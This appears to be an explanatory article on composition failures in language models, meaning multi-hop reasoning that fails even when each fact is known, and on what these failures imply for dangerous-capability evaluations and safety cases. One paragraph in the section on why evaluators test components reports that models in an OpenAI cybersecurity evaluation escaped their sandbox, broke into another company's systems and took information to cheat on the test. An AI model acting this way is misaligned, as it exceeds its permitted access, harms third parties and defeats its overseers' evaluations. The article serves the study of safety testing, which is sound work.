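# Composition Failures in AI Models and What They Mean for Safety Evaluations

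## What a composition failure is and why it matters for testing AI

In a composition failure, an AI model gets a whole task wrong even though it gets each part right when tested on that part alone. The simplest cases involve two facts. A model may know when Thierry was born and that Zinedine's closest friend is Thierry, but still answer the question "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?" wrongly. This example comes from *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), in which Karmim, Marti and colleagues trained small language models on invented biographies. A model that answered 97% of the single questions correctly got almost none of the combined ones right. Larger tasks can go wrong in a similar way. This makes it harder to test whether an AI model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, because many of the tests for such abilities cover the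 parts of the harmful task one at a time.

A component is a single fact, skill or step that a larger task needs. The question about Zinedine's friend has two components, both facts. Researchers call each lookup a hop and the unstated answer in the middle (Thierry) the bridge entity. A model that hasn't learned Thierry's birthday will also get the combined question wrong, but because it lacks a fact, not because of a composition failure. To separate the two, researchers measure the compositionality gap, the share of cases in which a model answers every sub-question correctly but the combined question wrongly.

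A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token takes one run through the layers of the network, called a forward pass. If the model has to answer immediately, it must identify Thierry and recall Thierry's birthday within the same forward pass, without being able to write down the name in between. If it can first write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, it can write down "Thierry" and then only needs to recall the birthday. So a model that fails when it must answer immediately may well succeed when it is free to write first.

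For longer tasks, a model needs a scaffold, which is the software around it that provides tools, memory and repeated turns, for instance by running the commands the model writes and feeding back the results. Inside a scaffold, a model can act as an agent, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as an AI system that can carry out complex tasks, use tools and interact with its environment with little or no human oversight. An agent can see that an attempt failed and try something else. Whether a model successfully combines the components of a task therefore depends partly on the scaffold, so a test score measures the model and scaffold together.

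In AI evaluation, elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. The AI Security Institute, the UK government's body for testing advanced AI, lists techniques for this in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, ranging from better prompts and command-line access to having several copies of a model criticise one another. Elicitation matters most in a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could do something that would enable severe harm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that safeguards cost money and get in the way of useful work, so developers use these tests to find out when a model is getting close to the level of ability that calls for them. While the model is well short of that level, the developer can argue that it is safe because it cannot do the harmful task, which is known as an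 inability argument.

### Four levels at which parts can fail to make a whole

Composition failures occur in tasks of very different sizes, and a remedy that works at one size may not work at another. Writing down the intermediate answer, "Thierry", makes the birthday question easy, but this kind of note-taking does little for a laboratory project that goes wrong because the cells died on the fourth day.

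When a model fails to combine two facts, it typically stops after the first. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on 20 two-hop questions. The models knew nearly all the individual facts but combined only about half of the pairs. When asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, for example, a model would answer "Denmark". The failure rate depends heavily on the models and the questions. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found failure rates of at most 18% on two-hop questions whose parts the model had answered correctly.

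A chain of similar steps can fail simply because it is long. *ImplicitHop* (2026) found that when the prompt contained the facts, every model tested combined two of them without a mistake. Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, still got 99% of three-hop chains right, but only 29% of six-hop chains. The added hops are the same kind of step as the earlier ones, so success on short chains is a poor guide to long ones. Long sums and long lists of routine edits carry the same risk, because a small chance of error at each step leaves a large chance of an error somewhere.

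Other tasks call for several different skills, so the model also has to choose the right skill at the right time and pass on the result in a form that the next step can use. Someone breaking into a company's network has to find a weak machine, get into it, learn what else it connects to and move on from there. A model might do well when tested on each of these steps separately and still fail to use a password it found in one file to get into the next machine. Google DeepMind's researchers describe a related hazard in systems that split a problem into nested subproblems. The system may lack information about the overall goal and its constraints while it works on a subproblem. It may also misuse a solution when combining the results because it lacks information about how that solution was reached. They compare this to the Challenger disaster of 1986, in which upper management did not take concerns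 from lower down seriously enough.

In projects that last hours or weeks, plans turn out to be wrong, and an early mistake may cause damage days later, when somebody has to notice and repair it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still listed recovery from basic errors in longer workflows as a weakness of leading systems. Progress since then has been quick on projects done entirely on a computer. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites a finding by the AI Security Institute that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months. Laboratory work has moved more slowly. The same primer reports that people without expertise were much better at writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus when they had help from an AI model, but a trial with 153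 participants in a real laboratory found no significant effect of AI on completing all stages of the work. That trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but it does show that a good written plan can be far from a finished experiment.

### Why evaluators test the parts separately

The most informative way to test whether a model could help an amateur build a biological weapon would be to watch an amateur try, but no responsible developer will run that test. Evaluators instead break the harmful task into components and give the model a proxy task for each. A proxy task is a concrete task that evaluators can feasibly run and on which performance should rise and fall with the ability they care about. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out this procedure for cyberattacks. It starts with the ways harm could occur, then identifies the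 abilities each would require, and then chooses proxy tasks with a pass mark.

The most obvious reason to test this way is safety. Google DeepMind's researchers give the example of using a multiple-choice test on how to synthesise a pathogen in place of the synthesis itself, and *Safety Cases* (2024) likewise recommends safe proxy tasks instead of any direct test of weapons development. Evaluators can test cyberattacks directly on an isolated network, but the isolation can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into systems belonging to another AI company, Hugging Face. Whatever composition failures those models were prone to, they managed to combine several steps of an attack. According to CSIS, they exploited an unknown vulnerability, gained higher privileges, moved across systems and took information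 that helped them cheat on the evaluation.

A benchmark of short questions is also cheap enough for a developer to run again on every new version of a model. An uplift trial, in which people attempt a difficult task with and without help from AI, takes far more money and time. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that such a trial may also not resemble the most likely attackers or the facilities they could use. Full tests of agents can be expensive even when the tasks are harmless. *PACE* (2026) offers a cheaper proxy for these tests, but warns that its predictions can drift when conditions change, and can mislead decisions about releasing a model if developers trust them too much.

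Short tests are also easier to score. A question can have one right answer, whereas a harmful project is hard even to define. For example, Google DeepMind's researchers consider a threshold at which a model "can help an amateur build a bioweapon" in a way that meaningfully increases the person's ability to cause severe harm. Before anyone can write a test for this, someone has to decide what increase is meaningful and which weapons count. Without an answer key, experts have to judge the results, and there may be few such experts. Evaluators also can't tell from a "fail" on a long task whether the model failed at the first step or the last, so some set milestones within the task and give credit for each one the model reaches.

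Finally, component tests can give early warning. On an end-to-end test, which runs the whole task with no help between steps, models may score zero for years and then suddenly start to succeed. Safeguards should already be in place by then. Scores on the components usually start to rise sooner. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), makes "early warning evaluations" of how close a model has come to a critical level a central part of its approach. The developer chooses a pass mark that it expects a model to reach some months before the dangerous level, and treats those months as a safety buffer in which to prepare.

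These are all good reasons to test components, but they don't show that the results add up to a result for the whole. That depends on how well the proxy tasks track the real ability. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) acknowledges that performance on proxy tasks does not always predict what happens in real situations. It suggests that before researchers extend a proxy's results to very different tasks, they check that the proxy can predict results on similar ones, with an out-of-sample R² above, for example, 0.25. This is not a demanding standard, because a proxy could meet it and still leave unexplained nearly three quarters of the variation in results that weren't used to fit the prediction.

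### Two opposite errors

When a model passes a test of every component of a task, an evaluator may wrongly conclude that it can do the complete task. This overestimates the model, because it may not be able to combine the steps. The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* tests the components an AI agent would need to copy itself across the internet, but explicitly declines to conclude that an agent that passes every test could do so. A developer that makes this mistake may restrict a useful model, or hold back a release, over a danger that does not yet exist.

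The opposite error is to conclude that a model lacks the ability because it failed the whole task. A model may fail an end-to-end test because it lacks a tool, more computing power or a second attempt, and someone with bad intentions could supply any of these. Google DeepMind's researchers cite a case in which better elicitation, including tools and a chain of thought, raised performance on a benchmark of cyber skills by as much as 20 times. The AI Security Institute reports that the gains from elicitation can match those from using five to twenty times as much computing power in training. Evaluators call an ability latent when a test did not show it but modest elicitation would. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also warns that a study may underestimate real adversaries if it ends before its participants have become proficient. This error is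 the more dangerous of the two because it can lead a developer to release a model without the safeguards it needs.

If the LessWrong post on warning levels is right, the rules of evidence in biology already favor underestimating a model's danger. A company needs evidence of something close to complete weapons development to conclude that a model has crossed a danger threshold, and it cannot ethically collect that evidence. It can conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold just by pointing to one part of the process that is missing or uncertain. These rules can lead to a finding of "not crossed" even when everyone acts in good faith, though the finding may still be correct in a given case. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's tests for chemical and biological risk, agrees with the company that its model probably fell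 short of the higher threshold, but suspects that one automated test gave the model too small a budget.

An evaluator cannot avoid both errors just by being cautious, because they call for opposite corrections. When a model passes every component test but fails the end-to-end test, one reader will see a composition failure and feel reassured, while another will suspect that an afternoon's work on the scaffold would fix the problem. The evaluator cannot tell who is right from the scores alone and has to look at how the model failed. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recommends doing some basic elicitation first, then sorting the remaining failures by whether further work would easily fix them. *Safety Cases* adds a more demanding check, which is to train the model further on demonstrations of the proxy tasks and see whether it quickly learns to do them. How much elicitation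 is enough remains an open question because, as Google DeepMind's researchers admit, there is always some way to improve a model's performance on a task.

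## How to tell a failure to combine from a gap in knowledge

When a model gets a combined question wrong, it may lack one of the facts, recall a fact only some of the time, or have both facts and fail to put them together. Ofir Press and colleagues proposed a way to isolate failures to combine in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022). They gave models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, and also asked the two sub-questions behind each one separately. Their measure, the compositionality gap, is a conditional frequency:

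compositionality gap = (questions with both sub-questions right and the combined question wrong) ÷ (all questions with both sub-questions right)

Suppose a model gets both sub-questions right for 600 questions, but gets 240 of those 600 wrong when it has to combine the answers. Its gap is 40%. Questions for which it got either sub-question wrong don't count.

Larger GPT-3 models knew more facts, but the gap between their scores on single and combined questions did not shrink. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) explains that scores on single questions rose faster with size. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) found something similar inside the Llama 2 models, where going from 7 to 13 billion parameters strengthened the first step of the reasoning but not the second.

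Later models have done better, though size alone has not closed the gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) reports a gap of 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, and 39% for the largest, with 405 billion. Nearly all of that improvement came before 70 billion parameters. Most of the models tested had to answer immediately, but OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons in writing first, had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, a model of the same generation.

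Khandelwal and Pavlick also tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 18 kinds of task, such as translating a word's antonym or naming the capital of a landmark's country. Across these tasks, how often the model knew all the parts did not correlate with how often it got the whole right. This suggests that success on the parts is a poor predictor of success on the whole, at least for a small model that can't write out intermediate steps.

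### When a model recalls a fact only some of the time

A weakness of the compositionality gap is that it counts one correct answer as proof that the model has the fact. Suppose a model recalls each of two facts on 90% of tries, and the tries are independent. If it answers both sub-questions correctly, the evaluator includes the combined question when calculating the gap. But the model must recall both facts again to answer the combined question, which it does on only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of tries. It therefore fails 19% of these questions even if it combines facts perfectly, and the evaluator would report a compositionality gap of 19%.

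A model that always recalls 90% of the facts and never recalls the other 10% would get the same score on single questions, but its gap would be zero, because the sub-questions screen out every fact it lacks. The gap therefore excludes errors caused by facts the model never recalls, but it can count errors caused by unreliable recall as failures to combine.

Recall is often unreliable, even in strong models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested how well models recall facts from Wikipedia and estimated that the strongest ones have stored over 95% of them. A model may retrieve a stored fact when asked one way but not another. Failures were concentrated among rare facts and reversed questions. For instance, a model may be able to name a book's author but not name the book when given the author.

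The distinction matters in safety testing because retrying often fixes unreliable recall. A model that recalls both facts on 81% of tries has a 96% chance of recalling both on at least one of two independent tries. If a model recalls both facts every time but still can't combine them, retrying may not help. An evaluator who mistakes unreliable recall for a failure to combine will think the model is further from a dangerous ability than it is.

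### The double-gate protocol

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, tried to filter out unreliable recall before measuring anything else. Take one of their examples, the question of which came first, the telephone or flight. The model needs to know that the telephone dates from 1876 and the Wright brothers' flight from 1903. The researchers check this in two stages, which they call gates:

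1. They ask about each fact in several different wordings. The fact counts as stable only if the model answers every version correctly.
2. They ask each sub-question by itself, in the form in which the combined question needs the answer. The model has to get all of these right too.

Only questions that pass both checks count. The failure rate is the share of these for which the model answers the combined question incorrectly.

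The added check on wording removed 15 to 44% of the questions that would have passed on the sub-questions alone, and it lowered the measured failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Unreliable recall therefore accounted for only a small part of the measured gap.

The check can't remove the problem completely. With four wordings per fact, as in this study, and assuming the answers are independent, a fact that the model recalls half the time passes only about 6% of the time, but one that it recalls 90% of the time passes about 66% of the time. If the model recalled every fact in the test 90% of the time, it would still fail 19% of the questions that passed, even if it combined facts perfectly.

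Yu and colleagues built 390 combined questions from 79 historical facts. Each question needs between two and eleven facts, a number they call its depth. At depth two, the model only has to say which of two events, more than fifty years apart, came first. In deeper questions, it has to rank several events, pick out those that came after a given event, or find one that falls within an interval. The facts don't have to form a chain like the one from Zinedine to his friend's birthday. The models had to rely on memory, but the prompt allowed one to four sentences of reasoning.

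All the models were open, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, which is small for 2026. Three were base models, with no training beyond predicting text. They gave stable answers so rarely that fewer than five questions passed the gates at any depth. Their errors therefore can't be attributed to a failure to combine. Three of the models with further training had nearly equal recall but very different failure rates at depth two (0%, 12% and 47%).

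| Model | Main type of further training | Stable recall | Failures at depth two | Failures in a larger test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning on checked answers | 87.7% | 0 of 17 (0%) | 0 of 360 (0%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Human feedback | 89.9% | 3 of 25 (12%) | 39 of 360 (10.8%) |
| DeepHermes-3-8B | Imitating written reasoning | 88.0% | 9 of 19 (47%) | 59 of 360 (16.4%) |

With only 17 to 25 questions per model at depth two, the exact percentages are unreliable. If Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 had the same true failure rate, all three failures would come from Qwen2.5 about one time in five. The difference between Qwen3 and DeepHermes is harder to explain by chance, since with equal rates all nine failures would come from DeepHermes only about one time in a thousand. But each model answered different questions, because each had passed the gates on different facts.

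The larger test is better evidence. Yu and colleagues wrote 360 short questions using facts that three of their models all recalled reliably. Qwen3 again made no mistakes, but DeepHermes failed only 16% of the time. So models with similar knowledge do differ in how well they combine it, though probably by much less than the 47 points Yu and colleagues emphasise.

Failures rose with the number of facts a question required. Qwen2.5 failed 70% of the questions that needed four facts and 81% of those that needed eight. The kind of question mattered at least as much as the number of facts. Among four-fact questions, Qwen3 failed 5 of the 13 that asked which events came after a given one, but 13 of the 14 that asked it to put four events in order. A failure rate for "combining four facts" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the model had to do with them.

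### Checking the diagnosis

If these failures come from combining facts, it should be possible to reduce them without teaching the model new facts. Yu and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5 with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct final answers to questions that needed two or four facts. Its failure rate on four-fact questions fell from 69.8% to 24.5%, while its recall of the individual facts changed by less than three points. Training it to imitate written-out solutions to the same questions raised the failure rate slightly, to 76.9%.

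However, the models may well have trained on the same questions they were later tested on, and so could have memorised some answers. Depending on the version, the training sets had 120, 210 or 300 questions, exactly as many as the benchmark contains at the depths used for training. Memorising can't have been easy, though, because training on the correct answers alone still left a failure rate of 63.8%. The fairest evidence comes from depths left out of training, and it shows that a little of the improvement carried over to longer questions. After training on two and four facts, the model failed 59.5% of the questions that needed six, down from 78.9%, and 74.2% of those that needed eight, down from 81.1%.

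Written reasoning had a larger effect. When the researchers let Qwen3 write at length before answering, it got 23 of 32 earlier failures right (72%). Its failure rate was then between 19% and 29% at depths four, six and eight, where it had previously climbed steeply. Better recall seems unlikely to explain the improvement. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that written reasoning can aid recall, but Qwen3's stable recall was lower with written reasoning (82.3%) than without it. Most of these failures therefore look like a shortage of working space when the model answers, not a permanent inability.

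A third check was to put all the facts in the prompt, so that the model didn't have to remember any. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 invented facts about families, places and numbers, and report that it failed 88.9% of the 36 combined questions whose sub-questions it had answered correctly. They conclude that the model's errors come from assembling facts, not from looking them up. But their separate results add up to 28 failures out of 36, which is 78%. The paper also contradicts itself on a set of 33 spatial questions, where it reports 97% accuracy, or one mistake, but lists 11 failures among 12 of those questions. *ImplicitHop*, by contrast, found that every model it tested combined two facts perfectly when the prompt supplied them. The 88.9% figure is best ignored until someone repeats the experiment.

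Scoring also introduces errors. Yu and colleagues used another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to mark the answers, and one of the researchers checked a sample of 225 by hand. Gemini accepted only about 57% of the answers that the researcher considered correct. The researchers deliberately included many borderline cases in the sample, so Gemini's usual error rate is probably lower, but most of its mistakes made models look worse. In a separate review of 251 apparent composition failures, 28% were scoring or format problems.

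Wording also affects the combined question. The researchers put 122 questions that had passed the gates to Qwen2.5 in three formats, and it gave the same answer in all three for only 24 of them. Without an instruction to reason briefly, it often declined to answer, even though it knew all the facts. The protocol requires a model to recall each fact under every wording but asks the combined question in only one, so some of what it counts as inability to combine facts may be a bad reaction to a particular prompt.

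### Right answers that don't come from combining

The errors described so far mostly make models look worse at combining than they are. A model can also look better than it is if it reaches the right answer by a shortcut. One of the 20 chains in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* goes from the Eiffel Tower to France, and from France to its capital, Paris. But "Eiffel Tower" and "Paris" appear together in many texts, so a model could answer "Paris" without using France as a step. Guessing also helps when there are few possible answers. For example, a random guess about which of two events came first is right half the time.

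*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) introduced a test called SOCRATES to rule these shortcuts out. The test excludes questions whose starting point and final answer might have appeared together in the training text, as well as cases in which a model could guess the answer or get it from only part of the question. The researchers then measured how often models answered the combined question correctly, without writing out their reasoning, when they knew both facts. Averaged across models, scores were about three times higher when the researchers allowed shortcuts.

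On SOCRATES, the best models combined the facts about 80% of the time when the bridge entity (the unstated middle answer) was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year. A single average for two-hop questions therefore depends largely on how many questions of each kind the test includes. GPT-4o's overall rate rose from 7.6% to 92.8% when it could write out its reasoning.

These models were from 2024, and newer ones do much better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions correctly without written reasoning, compared with 9.7% for GPT-4. Greenblatt designed the questions so that always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%, so guessing can't explain much of Gemini's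 score. The 60% isn't directly comparable with the SOCRATES results because the questions are different, but it means the 2024 figures are a poor guide to current models.

A model can also answer a whole question correctly after failing one of its parts, and this does not necessarily mean it took a shortcut. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* gave Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model two documents, sometimes in different languages. One question asked what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The first document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and the second gives her position, chief of protocol. The researchers kept only questions that the models they tested could not answer without both documents.

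When the question was in Chinese and at least one document was in another language, the model had failed the first sub-question in 33% of the cases where it answered the full question correctly. In English the figure was 12%. The model was probably using the information about Shirley Temple even when it couldn't give her name in reply to a direct question. The first document accounted for at least a third of the measured influence on the answer, and accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers added misleading documents on similar topics. In safety testing, then, failing a component test doesn't prove that a model will fail the task that depends on that component.

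The same study also found that composition failures made up as much as 18% of Gemma's wrong answers when the question and documents were all in one language. This figure is a share of the wrong answers, whereas the compositionality gap is a share of the questions whose parts the model can answer separately, so the two can differ widely. Suppose a model can answer both parts of 80 questions out of 100 but combines them correctly in only 72. Its 8 composition failures out of 80 give a gap of 10%. If it also gets the other 20 questions wrong, composition failures make up 8 of its 28 wrong answers, or 29%.

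When the researchers led the model through the sub-questions one at a time, its average score on the composition failures rose from about 7 to 40 out of 100, measured by how many words its answer shared with the correct one. The remaining shortfall is odd because the second sub-question has the same answer as the whole question, and the model had already answered that sub-question correctly once. Unstable answers or strict marking probably explain some of it.

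### What a valid measurement must control for

Since no filter guarantees perfect recall, a good measurement also needs a baseline, which is the score a model would get if it never failed to combine. Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) calculated one for school mathematics in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*. They joined problems in pairs, so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. If a model solves a share S₁ of the first problems and S₂ of the second when each stands alone, it should solve about S₁ × S₂ of the pairs. Only a score below this counts as a reasoning gap, so a model that scores 90% on each set alone and 81% on the pairs has none.

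With this correction, GPT-4o fell only 1.1 percentage points short, while the cheaper GPT-4o mini fell 14.2 points short despite similar scores on ordinary mathematics tests. So the differences between models remain even with a fair baseline. The product is an approximation, because it assumes that errors on the two halves are independent. It is also an average over the whole test, so it doesn't show why a model failed a particular question. The double gate works question by question but lets some unreliable facts through, so the two methods complement each other.

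Evaluators have to control for shortcuts through their choice of questions. They can teach a model invented facts, as Karmim and colleagues did with their fictional biographies, so that the combined answer can't appear in any real text. But invented facts may exaggerate the problem. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models which failed to combine two invented facts could combine an invented fact with a real one they already knew. A model that fails on invented facts may therefore still be able to combine facts it learned in its ordinary training.

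With real facts, evaluators need to make answers hard to guess and avoid pairs that often appear together. They should also confirm that the questions are answerable. Greenblatt did this by having Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answer them with written reasoning, and it got 96.8% right. It also got 99.7% of the single steps right, so a low score without written reasoning can't be due to unclear questions or missing knowledge, at least for that model.

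Evaluators should test the combined question as carefully as its parts. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, the smallest Gemma 3 model tested answered 11 of 20 combined questions correctly under each of two wordings, but only 9 under both. An evaluator should therefore ask the combined question in several wordings and on several tries, mark the answers by a method checked against human judgment, and compare models on the same questions. The sub-questions and the combined question should also be asked under the same conditions. If a model may write out its reasoning for the sub-questions but has to answer the combined question immediately, the difference in scores will partly measure how much writing out the reasoning helps.

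## Combining facts without writing out the steps

When a model has to answer a two-hop question immediately, it must look up both facts in the right order within a single forward pass. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks of layers that run one after another. At each layer, the network keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden representation, for every token in the prompt. Within the layer, attention copies information from token to token, and a small feed-forward network supplies much of the model's stored knowledge. During a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so if the model works out in layer 20 who performed a song, only the layers after it can use the performer's name.

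Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, traced how six models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters complete phrases such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The bridge entity here is John Lennon, and the answer is Yoko Ono. To see what a hidden representation contained, the researchers copied it into a different prompt that led the model to name and describe it. When a model answered correctly, the bridge entity typically appeared in earlier layers, at the word "Imagine", and the answer appeared in later layers, at the end of the prompt. In a 40-layer Llama 2 model, the bridge entity appeared at about layer 8 on average and the answer at about layer 17.

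The method revealed the bridge entity in 46 to 75% of correct answers, depending on the model. In at least 78% of correct answers, the researchers also found signs that information travelled from "Imagine" to the end of the prompt, mostly in the middle layers. For example, when they blocked attention between the two positions, the model no longer gave the right answer.

### Too late, or in the wrong form

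Biran and colleagues propose that a model can fail because it identifies the bridge entity too late. The second lookup then happens in later layers, which may not contain the necessary fact. For example, if a model stores the name of Lennon's wife in layer 10, it can use that fact to answer a direct question about Lennon, but not a question for which it identifies Lennon only in layer 12.

To test this, they took questions that a model had answered wrongly even though it could recall each fact separately. They copied a hidden representation from a later layer into an earlier one and continued the forward pass from there, so the representation went through the layers in between a second time. This "back-patching" produced the right answer for 32 to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and on which token they patched.

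Those figures are generous, because a question counted as fixed if any pairing of a later with an earlier layer worked. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 such pairings, so some successes may be luck. The evidence on timing is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared later in failed questions than in correct ones, but by three layers at most, and in the other two it appeared slightly earlier. The experiments support the claim that later layers lack the second fact better than the claim that the bridge entity appears unusually late. *Back Attention*, by Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, divides a lookup into four stages and likewise traces many multi-hop failures to the last stage, when the model extracts the requested attribute.

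In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans invented facts to avoid uncertainty about what a model had read. They made up 693 chains, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a city of birth. For example, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. They then fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished models further on a smaller set of examples. These examples covered the invented facts, with 30 wordings of every question. For 450 of the chains, they included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243 chains, the models saw only the single facts, in separate documents, and the researchers kept the combined questions for the test.

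The models learned the individual facts almost perfectly, and they did well on the new combined questions when they could reason in writing. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. The two open models didn't even assign the correct city a higher probability than a random city from the test.

This result is hard to explain by layer order alone. If the models had spread the facts evenly over their layers, the first fact would have ended up below the second in about half of the chains, and those chains should have worked. The researchers also tried to force the right order by training a Llama model so that it could store the first fact of each chain only in its lower layers and the second only in higher ones, but the model still failed to combine them. This training also damaged the model's recall of single facts, so the experiment isn't conclusive, but it suggests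 that layer order isn't the only problem.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the failure comes from how the model represents the bridge entity. A model learns to produce the word "Hay" when it learns whom Russ married, and to respond to the word "Hay" in a prompt when it learns where Hay was born. To answer the combined question, it has to use the internal representation from the first lookup as the input to the second, which it was never trained to do. Written reasoning avoids the problem because the model reads the name back like any other word.

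They tried to correct the form directly by training a Llama model with a reward for representing the bridge entity clearly at layer 10. The model learned to do this for the chains it trained on but not for new ones. The attempt therefore provides little evidence about whether a better form would have helped, and the explanation remains a hypothesis.

Two changes to the experiment made the failure only partial. One was to put both facts of a chain in the same training document, or in the prompt. Llama 3 8B then answered some combined questions correctly, though distracting text between the facts could lower its score. A shared document may simply allow a shortcut, since "Russ" and "Showing" appear together and the model can link them without going through Hay.

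The other change, which gives stronger evidence of combining, replaced the second invented fact with a real one. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that language or when it was released. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly without writing out the steps. No document could have linked Nadia to the creator of Scala, so the model must have combined the two facts. It knew the real facts only about 65% of the time, so perfect combining would have scored about 65%, roughly three times the model's score.

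The paper first appeared in 2024 as *The Two-Hop Curse*, with a subtitle stating that models trained on A→B and B→C "fail to learn A→C". The revised version drops that general claim and concludes that language models are "undeniably capable" of two-hop reasoning without written steps.

### What a model has to see in training

A real second fact may help because it has already appeared in the model's training data in many different ways. Researchers can test this by training small models from scratch, because they then know everything in the training data.

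Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer on an invented world of 2,000 entities, each linked to others by 20 facts. They gave it all the single facts and many two-hop combinations, then tested it on combinations it hadn't seen. After 14,000 training steps, the model had memorised its training data but got no more than 9% of the new combinations right. After about 50 times as many steps, it got almost all of them right. This delayed jump from memorising to generalising is known as grokking.

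The model seems to switch from memorising to combining facts because combining takes less storage. The training data held about seven combined facts for each single fact, so a model that memorised everything would have to store more than 300,000 facts. A model that combines facts needs only two copies of the single facts, a total of fewer than 80,000, with one copy in the lower layers for the first lookup and the other in the upper layers for the second. Training gradually favours the solution that needs less storage. In line with this, the model learned to combine much sooner when the researchers raised the ratio of combined to single facts, while adding more entities alone made no difference.

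The need for a second copy also explains where the model failed. Wang and colleagues excluded 5% of the single facts from all combinations in the training data. The model learned these facts just as well as the others but never learned to combine them with one another, even after two million training steps. Since these facts never served as a second step in training, nothing pushed the model to copy them into its upper layers. The same kind of transformer did learn to compare entities that had not appeared in any comparison during training. Comparing is easier in one respect, because the model can look up both facts at the same time.

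Karmim and colleagues found a similar limit in June 2026, using English sentences instead of symbols. They divided 100,000 invented people into two groups. Everyone appeared in simple biographies, but only people in one group also appeared in training text that combined facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. With the best mix of training text, the model answered 76% of the combined questions about that group correctly. Its accuracy on the same kind of question about the other group never rose above 2%, however well it knew the single facts about them.

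The wording of the combined text also mattered. Accuracy stayed at 2% when that text used only sentences that named the intermediate friend, but sentences that left the name out, as the test question does, raised it to 54%. Karmim and colleagues suspect that, even when it scored better, the model had learned associations about particular people instead of a reusable way to combine facts.

They conclude that a model can combine facts about a person without writing out the steps only if it saw combined facts about that person in training. Yet Llama answered questions about Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, and no training text had combined facts about her. The second fact in each chain may explain the difference. The friends of people in the unexposed group all belonged to that group, so neither fact in a chain had ever been part of a combination. The programming language Scala, by contrast, appears in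 many kinds of text, and much of that text probably relies on facts about Scala without stating them.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the two facts separately in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. Their eight-layer model also learned facts about an invented world of symbols, some of which never appeared in combinations during training. Late in training, the model began to answer correctly when the first fact in a chain was one of these held-out facts. It never did so when the second fact was held out, however well it had learned that fact by itself.

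Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how a model learns single facts. Its lower layers find the answer, and its upper layers only have to turn that answer into output. The upper layers are therefore not trained to look the fact up, which a two-hop question requires them to do. To test this explanation, the researchers trained only the upper layers on the neglected facts, feeding them in as hidden representations instead of words. The training contained no combined facts, but the model then did much better on the combinations it had failed before. This is good evidence for the explanation, at least in a small model, because changing the supposed cause largely removed the failure.

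They also built a simpler fix, a model that runs the same four layers twice so the second lookup can use the same stored facts as the first. This model learned to handle every type of chain.

These results bring the explanations of Biran and Balesni closer together. The later layers do lack something, but it may be practice at using a fact when the bridge entity is in the form that the first lookup produces. A large model trained on much of the internet will have had that practice with most famous facts, but it may not have had it with obscure ones. It could therefore combine well-known facts easily and still fail to combine specialist facts that it can recite.

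### Right answers with no trace of the middle step

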